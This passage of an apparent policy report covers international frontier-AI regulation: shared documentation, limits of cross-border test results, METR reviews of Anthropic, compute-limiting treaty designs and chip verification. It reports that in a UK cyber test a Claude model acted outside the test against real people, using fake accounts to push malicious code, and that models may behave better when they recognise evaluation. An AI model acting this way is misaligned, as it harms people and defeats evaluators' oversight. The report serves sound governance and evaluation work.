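Test results need the most careful description. The file would identify the exact version of the model by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any weight changes. It would also record which safeguards were on, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the scoring method and who ran the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government department ISED in the network's series, recommends that evaluators give enough information for readers to understand and trust the results and use them responsibly. The information given to a regulator should include the full records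 of at least some runs, since a score alone can't show why a model failed.

California's incident form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. The common form would add the model version, whether anyone had copied the weights, the countries affected, the harm so far and any continuing danger. The developer would send it to each regulator itself, because SB 53 lists the federal government, but no foreign government, among the bodies to which California may forward reports. Microsoft also supports common incident fields and national contact points.

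The European annex, which American regulators could ignore, would cover large-scale manipulation and fundamental rights. It might report how well the model changes people's political views in controlled experiments, how many Europeans use the model and what limits the developer has placed on political campaigns.

| Part of the file | Duties it would largely satisfy | Duties that would remain |
|---|---|---|
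| Compute estimate | The technical content of the EU notification | Notifying on time, arguing for an exemption, and New York's ownership disclosure and fees |
| Safety framework | Publication in California, New York and Illinois, and the Code's framework | Following it, updating it, and Illinois's annual audit |
| Test results | The risk summaries in California's transparency report, and evidence for the EU's evaluation duty | Hiring outside evaluators under the Code, answering the AI Office and reporting regularly on internal use |
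| Incident form | The content of an initial report to each authority | Each law's own triggers and deadlines, emergency warnings and follow-up investigations |
| EU annex | The extra societal risks in the Code | Reducing those risks, and the EU's copyright and training-data duties |

The developer would also have to keep the file long enough to satisfy every regulator. CSIS reports that the frameworks it compared generally require developers to keep documents for the model's life plus five years, and that the EU requires them to keep documents for ten years.

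A common file would save paperwork but not much testing. If the AI Office wanted a persuasion test that no American law required, someone would still have to run it. The file's main benefit would be letting two regulators see when they were relying on the same test and when a developer had told them different things.

### Why a test result may not travel

A regulator can accept a foreign document without checking it more easily than it can accept a foreign test. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that current evaluations fall short. The reasons involve both the tests and the models.

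Results depend heavily on how much help the model gets. If a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If regulators treated 50% as dangerous, a country that allowed one attempt would clear the model and a country that allowed ten would restrict it, even though both had measured correctly. Better tools or a more helpful prompt can also change the chance of success on each attempt.

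Rare behaviour adds to the problem because a small number of test runs can miss it. In a British cybersecurity test published in August 2026, evaluators asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. At a rate of nine in 43, an institute that made only five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions outside the test.

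The case also shows that a good result can be less reliable when a model recognises the test. Newer models behaved better in similar tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models recognising that they were being evaluated. If recognition explains it, the better scores are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. Repeating the test in another country wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the model might recognise it there too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

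Regulators also lack agreed pass marks, because companies set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August report included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Even parties using the same threshold may disagree about whether a model has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

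*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. As models improve, an agreement that names particular benchmarks could be out of date before regulators have learned to use them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Even a careful outside review may give another government less than it needs. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe.

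They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator that recorded only the "low risk" verdict would miss these reservations, which are the most important part. The verdict could also stop being valid with the next, more capable model, even if Anthropic kept the same safeguards.

For its review, METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not run its own tests. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. Another government that read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

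An earlier review by METR (2026), in May, found a similar problem. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, which a regulator deciding whether to allow the release would not have had.

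Direct access to a model helps evaluators, but they may still depend on its developer for information. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR's assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. A foreign regulator that accepted this assessment as independent would be relying largely on the company's own information.

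Anthropic gave METR much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, since a safety report that helped rivals train stronger models could add to the risk. But a regulator can't properly recognise a finding without seeing the evidence for it. The AI Office could order Anthropic to hand over the redacted evidence, while the British institute could only request it.

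## International agreements that limit or monitor compute

The AI Office can order Anthropic to produce evidence because Anthropic sells its models in the EU, but no government has that kind of power over another. If the United States or China trained a dangerous model in a military data centre, foreign regulators would have no right to see the records unless that country had agreed to a treaty allowing it. Several groups of researchers have proposed such treaties, most of which would limit or monitor computing power.

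### From paperwork to prohibition

Compute thresholds in current law mostly trigger paperwork and tests. A treaty could use similar thresholds to impose heavier duties, such as requiring developers to get a licence before starting a training run or to let foreign inspectors monitor it. The strictest proposals would ban training runs above the threshold worldwide.

A badly chosen threshold does more damage when it triggers a ban instead of a notification. Governments also have more reason to cheat on a ban, since a country that secretly trained a model while its rivals complied could gain a large lead.

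Cheating is also harder to catch under a treaty than under domestic law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a treaty's verification body needs very different things from hardware than a domestic regulator does. A regulator can question a company's staff and fine it for lying. A treaty body has only the access the host country allows and what other countries can observe from outside. A training total in FLOP exists only in records, which a government could falsify, but an inspector can count chips. Some proposals therefore also limit how many FLOP/s anyone may run in one place without supervision.

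### Four designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its own regulators enforced agreed minimum standards. According to Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023, the plan includes licences for large training runs and suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The plan excludes military AI, on which Trager and colleagues expect slower progress.

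Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. A country might have to apply these bans to keep its own certificate. Countries usually have to coordinate to enforce sanctions, but here members would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing them. The import ban still looks hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether a foreign engineer designed a gearbox with help from an uncertified chatbot. A chip sales ban would be easier to enforce.

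Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international system for frontier AI that is modelled on nuclear controls and relies on restricting chip exports. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power, writes rules to keep nuclear material out of weapons, and inspects sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries that don't follow those rules. Belfield's International AI Agency would do similar work for frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members could not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's standards. The agency could eventually send its own auditors into data centres, whereas Trager and colleagues would leave that work to national regulators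 so that foreign officials learn fewer trade secrets.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would require countries to make a developer pause only if government AI institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable. The institutes would examine every model above a compute threshold at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China as members. It would rely heavily on tests that, according to the British institute, can't yet certify a model as safe.

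The strictest design comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. Under its proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

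| Design | Trigger | Main duty | Supervisor | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | National rules that meet international minimum standards | International AI Organization, which certifies countries | Loss of access to members' markets, and possibly to their chips |
| Belfield | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Risk assessment before training, and independent tests | International AI Agency, which monitors companies and data centres | No large imports of advanced chips |
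| Scholefield and colleagues | A threshold that the institutes would choose | Audits during training, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Network of government AI institutes | None specified for a country that ignores a pause |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP for approval, 10²⁴ for a ban | No training above the ban, and monitoring of nearly all AI chips | Technical body under a council of the United States and China | Trade restrictions and visa bans, then sabotage or military force |

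### Why proposed bans range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

Only the last of these four designs bans training outright above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* compares it with three other proposals that include such a ban, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
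|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think a limit that is too high could be fatal. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly because it is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in mid-2025, and partly to leave a margin for better training methods. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty can't recall the ones whose weights are public, so the draft adds the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP to stop anyone from improving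 them much.

Treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would not have stopped any publicly known training run, because the threshold is about twice the estimate for Grok-3, the largest known model. Miotti and Aguirre rely on licences from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards, which would let a regulator refuse a dangerous run well before it reached the ban. The proposals therefore differ mostly on runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would forbid and Miotti and Aguirre would allow, with a licence required from 10²⁵.

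Proposed thresholds also seem to rise as frontier models use more compute. In 2023, according to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, about half the training compute Belfield gives for GPT-2, a 2019 model. The later proposal by Miotti and colleagues starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times higher. Negotiators would probably face the same pressure to raise the limit, since every year of delay adds models that a low limit would have prohibited.

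### What sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At half that speed, the whole set manages

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

and the time needed to reach the 10²⁴ ban is

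10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

On 16 chips, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of Grok-3's, would take about 2,000 years. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take about four years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips do about twice as fast. At either speed, training would be so slow that few people would use 16 chips to break the main ban.

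The limit is much less effective against further training of existing models. The same 16 chips reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months, or half that with the faster arithmetic, so someone could download a strong model and illegally improve it without owning enough chips to attract an inspector. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would only double the time. If training methods kept getting three times as efficient each year, in three years 16 chips could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and do it in under eight weeks. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

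Larger clusters are faster but easier to find. The table again assumes half speed, and most of its last column comes from *How to Catch a GPU*.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | What outsiders could see if nobody hid the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years | Nothing distinctive |
| 100 | 8 months | 630 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
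| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 years | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months | A very large building with a huge power supply |

A ban at a lower compute threshold gives more protection against dangerous models, but governments would find it much harder to check. A country would need more than 60,000 chips to break a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, and other countries would probably notice. It could break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks with only 1,000 chips.

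### Checking whether countries comply

**Chip sales records** are the natural place to start monitoring compute, because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the processors' finest patterns, and three firms make the fast memory used with them. Belfield thinks an international registry of chip sales could begin with reports from six companies.

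Sales records show who bought chips in bulk. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners using just public information. The records are less useful for finding where the chips are now, or who has them after a resale. After further tracing, perhaps a million chips would still have no known owner. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and were in one place, they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days. This worst case is unlikely, but it explains why Scher and colleagues want governments to search for existing chips as well as register new ones. Governments could start collecting records now. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial data as the most feasible kind of verification, ahead of remote sensing, inspections and special hardware.

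**Data-centre reporting** adds information about where chips are located. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit and would then update its list every 90 days. Cloud providers could also report customers who use unusually large amounts of compute. Such duties are easy to write into national law, but governments would learn only what people declare.

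Other countries can check for undeclared sites by satellite. In one test, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. This was a single public experiment, and intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberately hidden sites are harder to find, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

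**Inspections** show whether the declared chips are there and what they are being used for. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They would have more trouble recognising a dangerous use of an existing model, such as AI agents doing research to improve AI, because it can look like ordinary use.

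The draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But each one needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this, and would give both of them all the technical body's data.

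Inspectors have decades of practice in other fields. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras. Belfield notes that the agency did not have a model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. AI inspectors would need ways to check a company's work without seeing its trade secrets, and those methods are still at an early stage.

**On-chip mechanisms** could eventually replace some inspectors. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message, because a distant chip takes longer to reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 2,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims would answer at least 20 milliseconds late. Belfield's estimate of a few microseconds for a chip diverted from Europe to China is far too low. Other features could limit how many chips work together, or shut a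 chip down unless it receives regular electronic permission.

Most existing chips lack secure versions of these features, and an owner could refuse to install an update. Knowing a chip's location is also not enough to tell what it is computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a government cheating in secret, although weaker ones might take only months. Until the technology is ready, they want inspectors on site or the chips switched off.

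**Whistleblowers** might expose what satellites can't detect, such as a cluster inside a military base. A big secret project needs skilled people, who are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Unlike the NPT, their draft would protect whistleblowers, by cancelling confidentiality agreements that prevent reports to the coalition and offering asylum to informants and their families.

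Governments could adopt these rules quickly, but they can't count on an informant coming forward. A small, loyal team may keep its secret, and an engineer who informs in a country that jails dissidents takes a much greater risk than one in California. Rewards might help, though some governments would see them as payment for betraying the country.

### Access to chips as a reason to join

Countries that accept this supervision will want something in return, and access to advanced chips is the obvious offer. Belfield argues that countries can't rely on stockpiles, because each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years. Controlling advanced chips would affect little other trade, since they make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

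The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have the most control over the supply of chips. Britain is not among them, so its main contribution would probably be its skill in testing models. The EU has some leverage through the Netherlands, a member state. Chip-producing countries have a motive to join an agreement because they don't want companies to escape their rules by moving to a "compute haven".

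The nuclear comparison understates this leverage in one respect. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, whereas every sensitive nuclear product on the main international control list has between 6 and 59. In other respects, the comparison is too favourable to an "IAEA for AI". Critics of the proposal say that AI is intangible software, and Belfield replies that training needs enormous, visible and expensive equipment. That is true of training, but thieves can copy a finished model's weights, which is impossible with uranium, and chip controls do little about a model that has already leaked.

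The NPT's record is also mixed. It has 191 members and probably reduced the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues think the world could not survive even one such exception with superintelligence, so their draft agreement also covers countries that never sign.

### Objections and replies

Restricting chips creates an incentive to smuggle them. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small, but so many chips have no known owner that this estimate is uncertain. The proposed remedy is to give each chip an identity number, hold its last registered owner responsible if it disappears, and check chips at random. If smugglers had taken 10,000 out of a million registered chips, an auditor who tried to locate 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This would show that smuggling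 had happened, but not where the chips had gone.

Controls also encourage excluded countries to make their own chips. Belfield thought a fully independent supply chain was years or even decades away. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already makes some notable AI chips. They would restrict sales of chipmaking machines more tightly than sales of chips, because a factory can supply a country for many years after that country leaves the agreement. China would be much less of a problem for their plan if it joined, since inspectors could then monitor its factories too. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely. Such an agency could align safety rules among its members, but it could not credibly limit frontier training worldwide.

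Distributed training is a more serious threat to low limits. If ten people each owned 16 chips and linked them over the internet, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months, provided slow connections didn't delay them. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but it would be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into training methods that make it practical. A ban might slow such research, but many people already have the basic skills, and verifying that nobody is working on a piece of software is much harder than counting chips. Belfield concedes that progress in distributed training would weaken the case for chip-based institutions.

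Countries outside the leading group may resent such an agreement, as many resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Belfield mentions Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many advanced chips, and replies that US export controls already restrict buyers around the world. Under an agreement, they would at least know what they had to do to get the chips. That argument is stronger for countries the controls already shut out than for those that can now buy freely. Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier developers seats on the board and offer to monitor companies on their behalf. The draft from Scher and colleagues would give them less influence, because the Executive Council can choose never to add a third member.

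Some countries may refuse inspections. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control for years, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking randomly chosen racks for tampering. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but would require a country to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

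If a country still refused, their draft would let any member use force as a last resort, given credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Any unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits would be presumed to have that aim. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the 10²⁴ limit in about three weeks, so a government that suspected one would have little time for diplomacy. It might also be wrong about what the site was for. Scher and colleagues try to reduce this danger by setting deadlines of hours and days for answering accusations, and by requiring any attacker to explain publicly what it targeted and when it would stop. These rules might prevent some mistakes, but a nuclear-armed country could still treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war.

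## What governments have been willing to sign

No government has adopted any of these treaty designs. Since 2023, governments have signed a series of much milder statements on AI, and those with the most signatures generally require the least of their signatories.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They encouraged developers to test their models but set no thresholds and assigned nobody to check. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the EU and ten countries, not including China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before and after release.

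Governments came closest to a common threshold at Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on proposals for defining when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon and one that could evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign. The signatories had hoped to discuss their proposals before the next summit, in Paris, but governments did not agree on any thresholds there.

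About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris statement in February 2025, including China, India and the EU. It dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

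In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States, Britain and China again signed a joint declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. That same week Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still support the declaration because everything in it was voluntary.

The US, UK and EU have also all signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU.) Parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can exempt national security and have some choice in how they apply the rules to private companies. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and it contains no threshold for frontier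 models. The Biden administration signed it for the United States, and the current administration is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve it.

### Two statements in September 2026

On 2 September 2026, ministers from the G20 group of large economies agreed on a statement in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six subjects as pro-innovation policy, technology for prosperity, technical training, intellectual property, standards, and supply chains. Frontier safety is not among them, though the work on standards could come to include it. The ministers also adopted the Carolina Principles, which encourage countries to invest in basic research, help bring inventions to market, and support the use of trusted technology.

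Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said all 20 G20 members had agreed to the principles on emerging technologies (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). They could agree partly because Washington had asked little of them. Kratsios told the meeting that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, 2026). As the meeting opened, a White House official said the US would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

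Less than three weeks later, Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement that proposed such a body. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

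The Call is the strongest of these statements on frontier safety, but it does not define the capability thresholds. It also addresses the demand for mandatory testing to companies, which can't require their competitors to test. The European Commission can already order tests under the AI Act, but most of the other signatories would need new laws to do so.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The official list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries a day later, when the Dutch government published the text. Stanciuc may have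 counted Finland twice, or another country may have joined, since the list remains open.

| Text | Who signed | Who stayed out | Thresholds | Testing | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | No leading AI power | None | Encouraged | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK | China | Proposals to follow | Encouraged | None |
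| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | US, UK, EU and others | China | None | Risk and impact assessments | Reports to a conference of the parties |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and the EU | US and UK | None | None required | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | No leading AI power | None | None required | None |
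| G20 ministers' statement, September 2026 | All members, according to Lutnick | None | Not among its six subjects | Not among its six subjects | Not among its six subjects |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | US, UK, China, France, Japan and India | Mentioned but not defined | Mandatory before release | Through a possible new institution |

Only the convention can bind a country in law.

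The Call's signatories include few of the countries that would matter most in enforcing it. Only five of the G20's 19 member countries signed (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye), as did half of the ten members of the international network that runs joint model tests. Of the five places with the most control over the supply of advanced chips, only the Netherlands signed. Eight of the EU's 27 members signed individually, but the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, also signed.

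### France's own text

France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Its absence was surprising because President Macron had been discussing AI regulation with Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, shortly before the launch. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes a club of Western leaders who were recruiting one another by text message, which Carney agreed to join within ten minutes of being asked.

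Macron published a separate text on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Call for Control, the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process with laying the groundwork. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They also say results on incident reporting and verification are urgently needed.

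OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said it had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism is fair, because a voluntary text can't make a company hand over a model. Still, the main thing regulators need before they can rely on each other's tests is a common evaluation framework. If the signatories write one, it could be more useful than another general declaration on AI safety.

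### The Manchester Compact

Britain has signed neither the Paris statement of 2025 nor the Call for Control, but it wants to lead the next attempt. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office describes four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Closest existing duty | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
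| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | The EU Code's limits on unacceptable risk, including loss of control | Partly. An inspector can test a shutdown procedure, but no test can show that a model will always behave |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Reporting duties in the EU, California, New York and Illinois | Yes, if the inspector can see internal records |
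| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Outside evaluation under the EU Code, and Illinois's audits from 2028 | Yes |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | Duties to protect model weights | Only in part, through security and misuse controls |

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks are specific enough to write into law. The other two are goals that governments could sign while disagreeing about what they require. None of the four specifies which models would be covered, so the Compact would still need a compute threshold or some other way to choose them.

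Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, which he described as a dangerous tipping point. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) also reports his warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it. No guardrail directly covers automated AI research. A specific duty might require a company to notify the AI Security Institute before letting AI agents run a large part of its research, and to show that staff can stop the agents. Governments would find this harder to agree on than incident reporting, because it concerns the work that gives a developer its lead.

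The timetable is tight. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, and Britain wants an agreement by the time they meet in Manchester in November 2027. If frontier training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, the largest training run will grow by a factor of

5^(11/12) ≈ 4.4

in the 11 months between the summits. A threshold that covered only the largest models in Miami could cover many more by Manchester.

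Burnham plans to seek international agreement before passing a domestic law. This order would spare Parliament from having to rewrite a new law to match the Compact, give American companies less reason to delay releases in Britain, and avoid an early fight with Washington. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) calls 2027 hugely important for AI regulation and says Burnham wants Britain to lead.

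Waiting for the Manchester talks before legislating means Britain would ask others to accept independent checks it does not itself require. If the talks fail, Parliament will have waited a year for nothing. Even if they succeed, Britain will need a law to force an unwilling company to comply. The government could avoid most of these problems by introducing a short bill now, limited to model access and incident reporting, and leaving the details to regulations that ministers could update after Manchester. Meanwhile, the latest Budget added £500 million for frontier tests, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

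Another obstacle is that the G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Britain could probably get everyone to sign a Compact about as demanding as the Chapel Hill statement. If it wants independent checks, it may do better to publish a separate text that willing countries can join, as Norway and Finland did. Carney's proposal for a global "technology stability" body, reported by Zeff and colleagues, suggests a middle option. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and Carney later chaired. That board can't fine a bank or overrule a government. Its members agree on standards, put them into their own laws and review one another's progress. An AI version would be weak, but countries could start it without a treaty.

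### Washington, Brussels and London

The Trump administration mainly argues that the United States must stay ahead of China and decide for itself how to control its companies. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the members proposed for a UN scientific panel on AI. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, told Zeff and colleagues that he heard Trump saying only the competition with China mattered.

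Trump's own position has moved a little. He called warnings about existential risk a "hoax" in September, but Reuters reported in November that he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

The American position has reasonable arguments behind it. Most leading developers are American, so an international body would mainly supervise American companies on behalf of countries that have none. Its inspectors might also leak secrets to a rival. But Washington used export controls in June to block two American models, so it accepts government control of frontier AI when it makes the decision itself. British negotiators therefore have a better chance with a text that leaves every decision to national authorities and requires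 them only to share information.

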